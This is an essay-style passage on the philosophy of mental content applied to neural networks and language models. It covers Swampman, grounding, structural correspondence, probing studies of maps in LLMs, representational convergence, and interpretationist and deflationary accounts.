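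No network evolved to recognise photographs of wolves, but Shea allows that a system can acquire functions within its own lifetime. Roughly, a system has a function to produce an outcome if it produces that outcome reliably in varied conditions and does so because producing it in the past had good effects. Those effects can operate through natural selection or through feedback in learning. If a rat learns which arm of a maze holds food, its internal states can acquire contents from that learning, even though none of its ancestors ever saw a maze. The contents are the conditions that explain how the states helped the rat succeed.

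### Swampman

In 1987, Donald Davidson described a case that poses a problem for any theory that bases content on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact duplicate of a living man. Swampman walks home, greets the man's friends and asks for coffee. But his internal states have no history of selection or learning, so a historical theory implies that he isn't thinking about coffee. Davidson accepted that conclusion. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* calls philosophers "Swampman intuitionists" if they find the conclusion absurd and reject any theory that implies it.

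Defenders of historical theories can compare Swampman to a perfect copy of a banknote, which is a forgery because of where it came from. They can also argue that the strange result may apply only to his first hours. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled contents when he first appears but thinks he starts to acquire them once he interacts with things and learns from feedback.

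The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply the case to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Suppose a model's random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained model. They hold that the states of this "Swamp LLM" represent nothing, because no process selected them and so nothing makes some outputs successes and others failures. In a second case, a model goes through only the first stage of training but happens to end up with the weights of a model that went through every stage. It would have only the contents that the first stage can provide.

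The accident that produces the swamp model will never happen, but real models are copied all the time. Cappelen and Dever imagine a network trained on photographs of ducks in Oslo and then emailed to a computer in Austin, and ask whether the copy belongs to the same chain of reference. It seems natural to say that it does, because the training in Oslo explains why the copy has its weights, while the swamp model's weights have no such explanation.

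If a historical theory of content is right, a probe, an intervention or a sparse autoencoder cannot show by itself that a state has content, because it would give the same results on a trained model and on its swamp twin, an identical network that arose by chance. The researcher would also have to know that the network had been trained, and on what. An engineer who only wants to predict the model's next answer can ignore this history, because both models will give the same answer. The history matters for explaining why the internal states suit their roles so well, since the fit results from training in one model and is a coincidence in the other.

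### Whether training selects

Training by gradient descent nudges each weight up or down, whichever reduces the loss, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are. To see how this affects the wolf direction, suppose a single weight connects it to the answer "wolf", and the network starts by giving every photograph a 50% chance of showing a wolf.

For each photograph with the direction active, the procedure adjusts the weight in proportion to the error. The network initially gives each of these photographs a 50% chance of containing a wolf. If the photograph has a wolf, the correct output is 100%, so the procedure raises the weight by 0.5 units. If it doesn't, the correct output is 0%, so the procedure lowers the weight by 0.5. The 400-photograph album produces 110 increases and 90 decreases, for a net increase of 10 units. The weight keeps rising until the network gives these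 photographs a 55% chance, when the total increase (110 × 0.45) and the total decrease (90 × 0.55) are both 49.5.

The connection therefore exists because of the 110 wolves, much as hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood. This is the best reason to think that training can give states functions. Natural selection acts on a population of animals, while gradient descent adjusts a single network, but Shea's account doesn't require a population.

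Three doubts remain. A 2026 conference abstract, *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, questions whether training is genuine learning, or at least the kind of learning that can provide representational functions. It doesn't say what training lacks, so it is more a request for an argument than an objection. The arithmetic above supplies part of that argument by showing how a connection can persist because of its effects.

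Another doubt is that some states in a trained network will have no function and will only be side effects of something useful, like the thump of the heart. Heap and colleagues got good labels even from networks with random weights, where no state has a function. On a historical theory, an item that responds to "Fest" in such a network would have no content, however accurate its label. To assign content to a state in a trained network on such a theory, a researcher has to show that the state helped to reduce the loss.

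The last doubt is that any functions may belong to the people who choose the loss. Cappelen and Dever list three possible sources for an AI system's purposes: its designers' intentions, whatever promotes the system's own survival or the nearest equivalent, and the goals of the people and the system taken together. Even if the designers' intentions are the source, the system's content need not be derived, because choosing a target for training is different from assigning a meaning to an internal state. A trainer who rewards a dog for finding truffles chooses what counts as success, but the dog's state is presumably about truffles whether or not the trainer knows that the state exists.

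### Text and the world behind it

In the wolf calculation, the pushes came from labels. A husky labelled "wolf" would have pushed the weight up just as much. So it isn't obvious whether the direction's function concerns wolves or only the word "wolf". The problem is much worse for a language model, whose initial training uses only text. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the loss depends only on which token came next.

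Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. In their thought experiment, a very intelligent octopus taps a cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in the messages that two castaways send each other, and eventually cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. It has never seen a coconut or heard anyone explain the word, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to the castaways.

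Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree, arguing that what matters is referential grounding, the relation that connects a representation to the thing it is about. Linking words to images does not provide this, because an image inside a system also needs something to make it about the world. In line with the theories above, they require the state to carry information about the thing and to have the function of doing so.

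Training text carries information about the world because people wrote it, and what they wrote depends partly on how the world is. A model gets this information indirectly, but most people have never been near enriched uranium either, and they can still think about it because of what others have said. This comparison seems right as far as it goes, because information can still be about uranium after passing through other people's words.

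The function is harder to establish. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate the immediate job of predicting a token from the further jobs that a model might do by predicting tokens, such as describing the world correctly. They argue mainly that later training rewards these further jobs directly. In this later stage, developers usually collect pairs of answers, ask people which is better, and train the model to make the better kind more likely. Suppose the judges rank the answers only by how truthful they are. Success then depends on the facts as well as on what a writer would probably have written next. Training keeps the states that help the model get facts right, because they carry information about those facts. An account of content should allow for error, and this one does, because a false answer fails the standard applied in training.

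The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal procedure should determine whether a model has content, when the first stage of training does most to make models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière give a good answer, which is that being impressive and having content are different things. Many simple animals have states with content, and a system could produce remarkable outputs without any.

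It doesn't address another objection, that judges reward what they believe. If every judge thinks that people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, training will favour an answer that says so. This objection is the central challenge in the same conference abstract. Even if training is a kind of selection, a defender must show that facts about the world, rather than human representations of those facts, drove the selection. Otherwise a language model would represent only how certain groups of people represent things.

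If this objection relies only on the judges' beliefs, it proves too much, because it would also apply to children. They learn words from adults who correct them according to what the adults believe, yet a child whose parents think whales are fish can still think about whales. The child, however, can later see a whale, or read that whales breathe air, and change her mind. A model whose only feedback came from judges would have no comparable check. The case for content about the world is therefore stronger when some of the feedback comes from the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of RT-2, a robot-control model built on models that had learned from text and images. Its developers trained it further to turn camera images into actions that achieve a goal, such as picking something up.

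A camera or a body is not enough to ground a model's states without that kind of training. SayCan connects a language model to a robot but does not train the model on whether the robot succeeds, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think the robot adds nothing to what the model's states are about. They also doubt that CLIP has grounded states, because it is trained only to match photographs with their captions, even though the photographs come from the world. The same reasoning casts some doubt on whether the states of a classifier trained on labelled photographs are grounded, including the wolf direction.

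They make a more tentative case for the first stage of training. A situation can be described in many ways, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising the descriptions. Othello-GPT, a small model trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello, partly supports this. Many orders of play lead to the same position, and a model that tracks the position needs to learn only once which moves are legal there. Researchers found directions in the model's activations that recorded whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When they edited the activations to change one square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

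The states seem more likely to be about the board than about the sequence of moves, since changing a square had the effect the rules require. The case shows that predicting text can produce states about something behind the text, but it leaves open whether that something is part of the world, because a program can generate Othello games without a physical board. Othello also has a few exact rules, unlike most of what people write about. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this and claim only that the first stage may ground some states in limited domains.

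*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what use grounding is if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. Grounding amounts to less than understanding, as with the rat's position cells, but a researcher who knows what a state represents can at least tell when that state is wrong.

### What "high risk" means to a credit program

Cappelen and Dever start from theories of language rather than theories of mind. They are externalists, who hold that what a word or thought is about depends partly on things outside the speaker, such as her surroundings and the people she learned the word from. They compare content with money. A dollar bill's value comes from what people do with it, so nobody could discover why it is valuable by studying its fibres. They argue that researchers who look for content in a network's calculations are likewise looking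 in the wrong place.

Existing theories of content describe people. Saul Kripke held that a name like "Napoleon" starts with something like a baptism, and that each speaker then passes it on to others who intend to use it for the same person. A network takes no part in the original naming and has no such intentions. Cappelen and Dever propose finding a more general pattern that includes the human case, and then looking for that pattern in AI.

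Cappelen and Dever use the example of an invented program called SmartCredit, which turns down Lucie's mortgage application because she is "high risk". Programmers trained it on old cases that they had labelled by hand as high or low risk, rewarding it when its output matched the label. Cappelen and Dever suggest that this training plays the role of the baptism by anchoring the output to the property of being high risk, whether or not anyone understands the calculations in between.

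The disjunction problem arises again in the training data. Suppose a programmer, Pat, wrongly marks three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. The program could then be anchored to "high risk" or to "high risk, or one of A, B and C". If content depends on what the marked cases really had in common, Pat's mistakes become part of the meaning. The sensible answer is that they are just mistakes, but that requires content to depend on what Pat intended to mark, which brings a person's intention back into the account.

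The choice of scoring rule may also matter. If a borrower is in fact high risk and the program lowers its estimated probability of high risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, one common rule increases the penalty by less than 2% and another increases it by 50%. If SmartCredit tends to be confidently wrong about people who speculate in bitcoin, its output might mean "high risk" or "a bitcoin speculator, or high risk", depending on which rule we use to decide what the program is tracking.

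To choose between such options, Cappelen and Dever ask which interpretation would give the most knowledge to the people who use the program. The answer can depend on how many speculators there are, or on whether the bank lends to speculators at all. This is an honest way to choose, but it implies that if the bank changes its lending policy, the program's output could come to mean something else without any change in the program or its training. That looks much more like derived content than like content the program has of its own.

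The part of the proposal about training doesn't need this principle. It works well for outputs because the marks and scores apply to them directly. Cappelen and Dever leave internal states for later. Nobody marks internal states by hand, so the account of anchoring can't simply be extended to the wolf direction.

They also consider doing without content. A person could treat a stop-sign detector's blinking light as evidence of a stop sign without claiming that the light means anything. They object that we need a reason to expect the light to stay reliable. The detector may be responding to some obscure pattern of pixels that went with stop signs in training, and changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice can separate that pattern from stop signs. This is a good warning, but it applies just as much to a detector whose light does mean "stop sign", because having the right content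 doesn't make a state reliable.

### What learning would correct towards

All these historical theories base a state's content on what shaped it. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that such theories struggle to explain how a state can have a definite content and still be wrong. The more closely a theory ties content to what the state tracked in the past, the more past confusions it includes in the content. Buckner proposes instead that an animal's state represents, roughly, the thing that the animal would come to track better as it noticed its failed predictions and learned from them.

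For example, suppose a young dog barks at the postman and at anyone else in a red jacket. If it would stop barking at the others after finding that they deliver nothing, the state behind its barking was about the postman all along, and the other barks were mistakes. If no experience would change its behaviour, there is less reason to call them mistakes. This view allows for errors, but Buckner writes in his abstract that the learner's own capacities for evaluating and changing its representations limit what can count as an error. Swampman would have content at once, because he would correct himself as the original man would.

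The view suggests an experiment on the wolf direction, in which the researcher continues training with many images of wolves on grass and many of empty ski slopes. If the direction gradually came to respond to wolves, that would favour the interpretation that it means "wolf". If it kept responding to snow and the network built a separate wolf detector, that would favour "snow".

But Buckner's theory is about agents that detect their own errors. In this experiment, the researcher chooses the photographs, supplies the labels and runs the training. With different labels, she could just as easily train the direction to track huskies. A classifier with fixed weights doesn't correct itself once training ends. A language model may detect and revise a wrong answer within a conversation, but this changes its activations, not its weights. The theory therefore fits systems that keep learning from their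 own mistakes much better than it fits a finished model.

### Reading goals and beliefs off the facts

Some AI safety researchers hope to inspect a trained system and find out what it believes and what it wants. The forum dialogue with the horse and the cow raises a problem for them. Its two speakers, John and Steve, argue as follows:

1. Interpretability methods are mostly correlational. A researcher looks for an activation that appears when, and only when, horses are involved.
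2. A network can be wrong about horses, so its real horse state will sometimes be active without a horse and inactive with one.
3. A purely correlational method will therefore miss the horse state, or will conclude that it has a mixed meaning such as "horse, or cow at night".
4. To count these cases as errors, a researcher needs a standard of correctness, and correlations don't contain one.

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* leaves open the possibility of reading content off physical facts. Its speakers point out that an activation's function could supply the standard for whether it represents correctly. If training optimised an activation to appear when horses are present, it represents horses even when it misfires. John, one of the speakers, is not committed to this solution, but he takes it to show that the barrier is "not intractable".

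The first premise is less true than it was, because researchers now intervene on activations as well as looking for correlations, as they did with Othello-GPT. But an intervention only shows how a state affects the output, and a state that wrongly fires for a cow pushes the output towards "horse" just as it does when it correctly fires for a horse. Interventions therefore don't supply a standard of correctness either, and the argument still holds if the first premise is broadened to include them.

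The third premise is too strong. A researcher can suspect that a state is about horses even if the correlation is imperfect. If the misfires all happen in the dark or with blurred pictures, poor viewing conditions explain them better than the hypothesis that the state is also about cows at night. This is ordinary scientific judgement and it can go wrong, but it often gives a good reason to prefer one content to another.

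One commenter on the dialogue rejects the fourth premise, suggesting that a horse state that responds to a cow at night is mistaken if it leads to bad predictions. Suppose someone in this state is about to point a torch at the animal. If the state makes her confidently expect a horse, she is wrong. If it makes her give each animal a 50% chance, the state may really mean "horse or cow at night". By this test, the wolf direction in the 400-photograph album is not mistaken about an empty ski slope, because the network gives such photographs a 55% chance of showing a wolf and 55% of them do.

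This is attractive because a researcher could apply it to a finished network without knowing its history. But it assumes that the later predictions already have content, since something has to make one of them a prediction of a horse. That assumption is fairly safe for a language model's final output, where a prediction is about a token and everyone can see which token comes next. But there it gives the wrong kind of standard because, as Steve observes, a model that continues a text with "the earth is flat" may be predicting that text very well.

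The conclusion also depends on what counts as a physical fact. A network's training data, loss and weight updates are physical facts, and developers can record them far more completely than anyone could record an animal's history. If a historical theory is right, researchers may well be able to read content from the facts, provided they have the training records as well as the finished weights. That would count against methods that look only at weights and activations, and it would give people outside a company a reason to ask for its training records as well as a copy of its model.

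Interpretability researchers with training records would still need a theory of how to use them, and philosophers have not agreed on one. *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* recalls that work on explaining content in natural terms was central to philosophy in the 1980s and stalled in the mid-1990s. It attributes this to the fact that no main approach gives a remotely plausible account of all mental states. Causal theories, for example, have trouble with beliefs about Santa Claus, who has never caused anything. Interpretability researchers may not need a theory that covers everything. For Santa Claus, another commenter reasonably suggests judging beliefs about him against the cultural idea of Santa Claus, so that anyone who thinks he is green and hates fun is wrong.

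The content of a goal is harder to explain than the content of a belief. A belief about horses should at least coincide with horses most of the time, but a goal often concerns something that hasn't happened yet and may never happen. A historical theory can say that a goal state represents the outcome it was selected for bringing about. But suppose developers train a robot to fetch a red ball that always lies in the left-hand corner. Every reward for fetching the ball would also reward going to that corner, so the training records would fit both goals. The developers could test the robot by moving the ball. If it still went to the corner, they would know what to expect from it, but they could disagree about whether it had the wrong goal or had the right goal and was mistaken about where the ball was.

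## Content from structure and from the interpreter's best account

Training records could not settle what the ball-fetching robot wanted, and historical theories also imply that Swampman's states have no content, which many people find hard to accept. Two other families of theory focus more on what a system is like now. According to structural theories, a system's states represent things partly because relations among the states match relations among the things. According to interpretationists, a system's states have whatever contents the best overall interpretation of the system assigns them.

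### Four cities in two units

Towns that are close together in Europe are also close together on a map of Europe. Structural theories apply this idea to internal states. A set of states represents a domain when relations among the states mirror relations in the domain and the system uses the match.

To state the matching condition, let f assign one thing in the world to each internal state. Let R be a relation among the states and S a relation among the things. Then f is a structural correspondence if, for all states a and b:

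R(a, b) if and only if S(f(a), f(b))

R and S can be different kinds of relation, and they can hold among more than two items. For a map, a useful relation compares two distances. If gap(a, b) is the distance between two activation patterns and km(x, y) is the distance between two cities, the condition for all states a, b, c and e is:

gap(a, b) < gap(c, e) if and only if km(f(a), f(b)) < km(f(c), f(e))

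Suppose a network has a layer of two units, and the names of four cities produce the activations London (0, 5), Paris (3, 7), Madrid (12, 2) and Rome (11, 15). The distance between London and Paris is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6.

| Pair of cities | Distance on the ground | Gap between activations |
|---|---|---|
| London and Paris | 340 km | 3.6 |
| Paris and Madrid | 1,050 km | 10.3 |
| Paris and Rome | 1,110 km | 11.3 |
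| London and Madrid | 1,260 km | 12.4 |
| Madrid and Rome | 1,360 km | 13.0 |
| London and Rome | 1,430 km | 14.9 |

The values in both columns increase from top to bottom, so the condition holds. The scale varies a little, from about 94 to 104 km per unit of activation, and the map is rotated a quarter turn, with the first unit's activation increasing towards the south and the second's towards the east. Of the 24 ways to pair the four cities with the four patterns, only this one preserves the order of the distances.

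The patterns would match four villages on a small island just as well as they match these cities, if the villages were arranged in the same shape. Newman objected that a match is easy to find if we may choose any relation we like. Here we chose the relation beforehand, and we still can't tell from the match which places the patterns are about.

This is why structural theories also require the system to exploit the match. Suppose the network answers "Is Madrid or Rome nearer to London?" by comparing the gaps 12.4 and 14.9. It gets the right answer because the gaps match the distances between the cities, not because they match the layout of the island. If Rome's pattern moved to (4, 8), its gap from London would shrink to 5 and the network would wrongly answer "Rome". We could then explain the error by saying that the network represents Rome as too close to London. But this explanation requires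 (4, 8) to be a pattern for Rome, presumably because the word "Rome" produces it, so the structural account still depends on a causal link.

The rat's place cells are a standard biological example. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains that cells for neighbouring places tend to excite each other, so the links among the cells match the layout of the rat's surroundings. In some models of route planning, the brain finds a short path to the rat's goal by running through these links before the rat moves.

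### Can networks with different units share a content?

The philosopher Paul Churchland applied the structural idea to neural networks. He treated a network's possible activations as a space, with one axis for each unit, and held that a state's content depends on its position relative to the network's other states. On this view, two networks share a concept if their states for it have similar relative positions.

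Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that nobody can compare positions in two spaces without first matching their axes. If the axes are units, matching them requires already knowing which units in the two networks stand for the same thing, but the theory was supposed to explain what states stand for. Two networks may also have different numbers of units, and no distance is defined between a point like (3, 4) and a point like (1, 2, 2). People's brains differ in the same way, so the theory seemed to imply that no two people could share a concept.

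Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied in 2000 with an experiment. They compared distances within one network with distances within another, which requires no matching of units. For example, suppose one network has two hidden units and another has three:

| | Network with two units | Network with three units |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Orange | (3, 4) | (1, 2, 2) |
| Blue | (12, 5) | (2, 3, 6) |
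| Distance from red to orange | 5 | 3 |
| Distance from red to blue | 13 | 7 |
| Distance from orange to blue | 9.1 | 4.2 |

The correlation between the two lists of distances is about 0.98, although the networks share no units. Laakso and Cottrell trained real networks to sort colours, and these arrived at similar sets of distances despite having different numbers of hidden units and different input codes.

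This is a good answer to the claim that such networks cannot be compared, but it does less to explain what their states are about. Laakso and Cottrell knew which states to pair up because they had shown both networks the same colours. A network that sorted musical notes might happen to have the same distances between its states, and we would not conclude that those states were about red and blue. Churchland needs something more than relative position, such as exploitation or a causal link to colours, to rule out that interpretation.

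Neuroscientists face the same matching problem when they compare a model's units with brain recordings. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed instead comparing tables of how differently each system responds to each pair of stimuli. But Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that this method can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about mechanism, which may explain some of the conflicting results about whether image networks see as primates do.

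### Maps of the world in language models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map from Llama-2, a family of language models. They ran 39,585 place names through the models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' activations. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. On places the probes had not seen, R² reached 0.91 for the largest model. It was 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. More flexible probes did hardly any better.

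Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a probe could predict the locations of cities well even if the model contained no map. Suppose the model records only that Paris and Marseille are in France. A probe could learn where France is from its own training data and place both cities in the middle of the country, so the geography would come from the probe rather than the model.

To test for this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training, then used the probe to predict the locations of that country's cities. They scored each prediction by the share of other places that the probe put closer to the city's true location than it put the city itself, so random guessing would score 0.5. In the largest model, leaving countries out worsened the score from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this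 weak evidence that the model had learned the layout, and acknowledged that the model might be using groupings that cut across countries.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated part of this work with static word vectors. Each word has one fixed list of numbers, calculated from the words that tend to appear near it, and no network processes the name. Averaging the vectors of the words in a place's name gave an R² of about 0.5, against 0.88 for the smallest Llama-2 model. Vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places with the same name, gave 0.79. Some of the clues were odd, such as eastern places being closer to British spellings like "learnt" and western ones to the names of American universities.

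Barenholtz also calculated that someone who knew only which country each place was in could score about 0.96, so even an excellent score is weak evidence that a model has a map. Within countries, predicted and true latitude correlated at only 0.35 for Llama-2, though this was well above the 0.06 for one set of word vectors. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every method did worse than guessing the continent's average position.

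The results from Llama-2 show that a researcher should compare any result about a language model's map with what word associations alone can achieve. They don't establish how good a map a current model has, and Barenholtz does not conclude that language models have no maps.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain where the associations get their shape. How often two months appear together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year. They prove that this regularity makes simple word-vector models arrange the months in a circle, as large language models also do. The circle survives even if researchers remove every sentence that mentions two months together. Karkada and colleagues trace this to a hidden variable that influences many words at once. The time of year, for instance, affects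 how often people write about snow, harvests and beaches. So the months form a circle because of patterns in text that the seasons produce.

### Whether the model uses the map or the text

If a model's activations match both the world and the statistics of text, a structural theorist has to find out which match the model exploits. Williams divides this into two questions.

One consideration is whether the relations among the states affect later processing. Nerve cells might vary slightly in colour, and someone could find a match between their shades and the distances between cities, but nothing in the brain responds to those shades. In language models, some relations do affect later processing. Williams describes experiments in which adding a vector to a model's activations moved its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The same vector also moved "China" towards "Beijing" and "Somalia" towards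 "Mogadishu". It had no effect in 37% of cases, so the mechanism is more complicated than one addition.

The other question is whether the match explains the model's success, and the answer depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków but most people keep writing "Warsaw". A model trained only to predict text still succeeds by answering "Warsaw", but a model also trained to give true answers now fails. Williams, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, takes the standard of success from training. A structural theory of this kind therefore depends on history, and it would deny content to a swamp model with the same map as a trained one.

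A model trained only on text could still have a map of the world and use it to make predictions. For example, to continue a story in the voice of someone bad at geography, it could start from the correct facts and then alter them. Or it could rely entirely on which names tend to occur together.

Williams proposes an experiment to separate these possibilities. Writers probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. A researcher could adjust the activations to fit the true capitals more closely, and separately to fit the most common pairings. If the model relies on a map of capitals, the first change should improve its predictions more than the second in at least one layer.

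A 2023 experiment by Yida Chen and colleagues came close to this. They pushed activations away from a city's true coordinates, and the models became worse at identifying the city's country. But they did not test the rival possibility that the activations matched word statistics. They also scored the answers by whether they were true, although the models had learned only to predict text. Both gaps are probably hard to close, because what people write about places usually matches the facts. An experiment that closes them can only use cases where the two differ.

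### Do models converge on reality?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that as models become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even when one model learns from pictures and another from text. They attributed this to the models all approaching the same statistical model of reality. They called the idea the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's view that a single reality lies behind appearances.

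They tested this much as Laakso and Cottrell had compared their colour networks. A researcher gives a vision model a set of pictures and a language model the matching captions, then checks whether pictures that are close together in one model have captions that are close together in the other. Some measures compare the similarities among all the items at once. Others compare only neighbours, for example by counting how many of a picture's ten nearest pictures have captions among the ten nearest to its own caption.

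*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. For measures that compare all the items, the chance score grows with the number of units. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two with 24 layers give 576. The number of units affects neighbour measures much less. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, chance alone produces an overlap of 10/1,023, or about 1%, however many units there are.

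To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairs, so that each picture had the wrong caption, and recalculated the best score across layers each time. They then took a threshold that the scores from shuffled pairs rarely exceed. The corrected score is the real score's excess over the threshold, divided by the largest possible excess. For example, suppose two small models score 0.30 against a threshold of 0.20, and two large ones score 0.44 against a threshold of 0.36. The corrected scores are 0.10/0.80 and 0.08/0.64, both 0.125, so the apparent convergence disappears.

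The result was similar for 204 real pairs of vision and language models. After correction, the correlation between one common measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are near each other but not on how far apart they are. In the cities example, London's nearest neighbour would be Paris in both models, but the distance to Rome might differ. The researchers describe this as refining the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it.

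The correction may remove too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the problem comes from using the best match across layers, because a layer with a high chance score can set the threshold even if the real match is in another layer. In one family of language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, either in the middle or at the end of the language models, the correction did not change the trend's direction. They conclude that convergence in overall structure "remains open".

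They also doubt an argument that even the agreement about neighbours is fragile. Koepke and colleagues had found that the overlap collapses when researchers use many more items. But the ten nearest of 1,000 items are the nearest 1%, while the ten nearest of 100,000 are the nearest 0.01%, so the larger test requires agreement on much finer distinctions. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of items, the overlap stayed fairly stable in Shi and colleagues' main tests.

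Landau and Keren argue that even if the statistical dispute ended in favour of full convergence, we still wouldn't know what any model represents, because agreement between two models can't solve the disjunction problem. The wolf direction shows why. If engineers trained a hundred classifiers on photographs in which nearly every wolf stood in snow, the classifiers might agree closely, and all of them might put an empty ski slope near the wolves. Their agreement would be real and would have a common cause outside the networks, but it wouldn't determine whether their shared state meant "wolf" and was often wrong, or meant "snow" and was usually right.

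Landau and Keren allow a weaker reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produced their data. This reading doesn't require a theory of content. To support the stronger claim that models represent reality, they recommend studying what the shared structure does in particular tasks, which is again the structural theorist's demand for exploitation.

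### The best overall interpretation

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett started with what an interpreter can learn from outside the system, whereas the methods so far look for a match inside it.

Davidson asked how someone could understand a speaker without knowing any of his language. Suppose Kurt says "Es regnet" on many rainy days, and the interpreter guesses that it means "It is raining". One dry day, Kurt hears water dripping from the gutter and says it again. Either the words also cover dripping gutters or Kurt has made a mistake, and the interpreter can't tell which from this remark alone. But if Kurt then picks up an umbrella, looks outside and puts it back, his behavior makes more sense if he was mistaken. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter should prefer the account on which the speaker is mostly right and mostly reasonable. The interpreter can recognize Kurt's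 error because Kurt gets so many other things right.

Dennett applied a similar approach to animals and machines. Taking the intentional stance towards a system means assuming it has the beliefs and goals it ought to have in its situation, and predicting that it will act sensibly on them. Dennett held that if these predictions work reliably, the system really has those beliefs and goals, and there is no further fact to discover about whether it does.

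In one of Dennett's examples, the designer of a chess program complained that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. This was useful to know when playing against the rival, but no line of its code stated such a rule. The tendency came from many other instructions working together. Post-hoc content attribution therefore isn't peculiar to neural networks. Even though this program was full of designed symbols, someone had to watch it play to find out what it "thought" about queens, which for Davidson and Dennett is the normal way to find out what anyone thinks.

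Davidson's and Dennett's views still give the past some role. Davidson accepted that Swampman has no thoughts at first because he has never interacted with the things his words seem to be about. Dennett's approach makes it easier to credit Swampman with thoughts, since his behaviour is as predictable as that of the man he duplicates.

These views also give little direct support to a label on part of a network, because they assign beliefs to Kurt or to the chess program as a whole. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) defends separating beliefs from parts, although, unlike Dennett, she treats beliefs as inner causes of behaviour. Her opponents had argued that if the mind is a network in which every unit helps to store every fact, no particular part of it could be the belief that causes an action, and so people have no beliefs. Egan agrees that the interpretations of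 such a network's states are not obvious from the states themselves. But she argues that when people talk about beliefs in everyday life, they make no claim about how the brain stores them. By the same reasoning, a language model might believe that Warsaw is the capital of Poland even if researchers never find a direction for that belief, and finding one would not be enough to show that the model has it.

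### Content as a gloss on a computation

Egan's later work does apply to internal states. In the *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* (2026), she divides a scientific explanation of an ability into a theory and a gloss, an informal description that serves some purpose. The theory specifies what the system computes, how, and which features of its normal surroundings make the computation useful. Statements about what a state represents in the world belong to the gloss.

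We can pair the physical states of an adding device with numbers so that its output always stands for the sum of its inputs. Egan calls these numbers mathematical contents, and she thinks the pairing is justified because it describes how the device's causes and effects are organised. Similarly, some cells early in the visual system take in the brightness of points in an image and output how quickly the brightness changes. This description doesn't mention objects. A scientist who adds that the cells represent the edge of a table is connecting the computation with what she wanted to explain, which is how people see tables.

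The same state in a frog correlates with flies, frog food and small dark moving things. According to Egan, a scientist may say it represents "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, "food" to explain how the frog survives, or "small dark moving thing" to explain how the mechanism catches prey. Millikan and Neander disagreed about which content is correct, but Egan holds that each description can be right for its own purpose.

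On this account, the theory of the wolf direction includes the weighted sum that produces its score, its effect on the answer "wolf", and how often it is active with and without snow. An engineer who wants to predict mistakes may call the direction "snow", while someone who wants to grade the classifier against its job may call it a poor wolf detector. They have the same facts and need not be disagreeing about the network.

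Critics doubt that the theory and the gloss can be separated so neatly. In a comment on Egan's summary, a reader argued that a scientist who identifies a "prey-catching mechanism" has already interpreted the frog, since a chemist could describe the same events without mentioning prey. Egan replied that the ability being explained does involve content, but it doesn't follow that the explanation does. This reply is fair, because an explanation doesn't have to use every term in the question it answers.

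Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, raises a more serious problem. If scientists need content to decide which computation a system performs, and content is only a gloss, then the computation is partly a gloss too. For example, scientists can describe the electronic gate as computing either AND or OR. If they choose AND because high voltages stand for a wolf and for its being in the field, they have used content to choose the computation. Egan could answer that both descriptions capture the same causes and effects, so the choice makes no difference to the theory. That answer works for the gate but not for the XOR network, where different algorithms passed the same tests and were not translations of each other.

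Another critique, *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, accepts that some talk of content is only a gloss but argues that in parts of cognitive science such talk belongs to the theory itself. The generation unit in the family-tree network may show how, if the word "generation" describes a pattern in the unit's effects that a list of weights leaves out. Egan can call this pattern a fact about the computation and its surroundings, but then it is unclear what she is denying when she calls the content a gloss.

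### Whether content depends on the observer

Many people feel that these views make content too easy to attribute. If a state means "snow" because somebody finds it useful to say so, the researcher hasn't discovered anything, and the network's content is derived, like a fuel gauge's.

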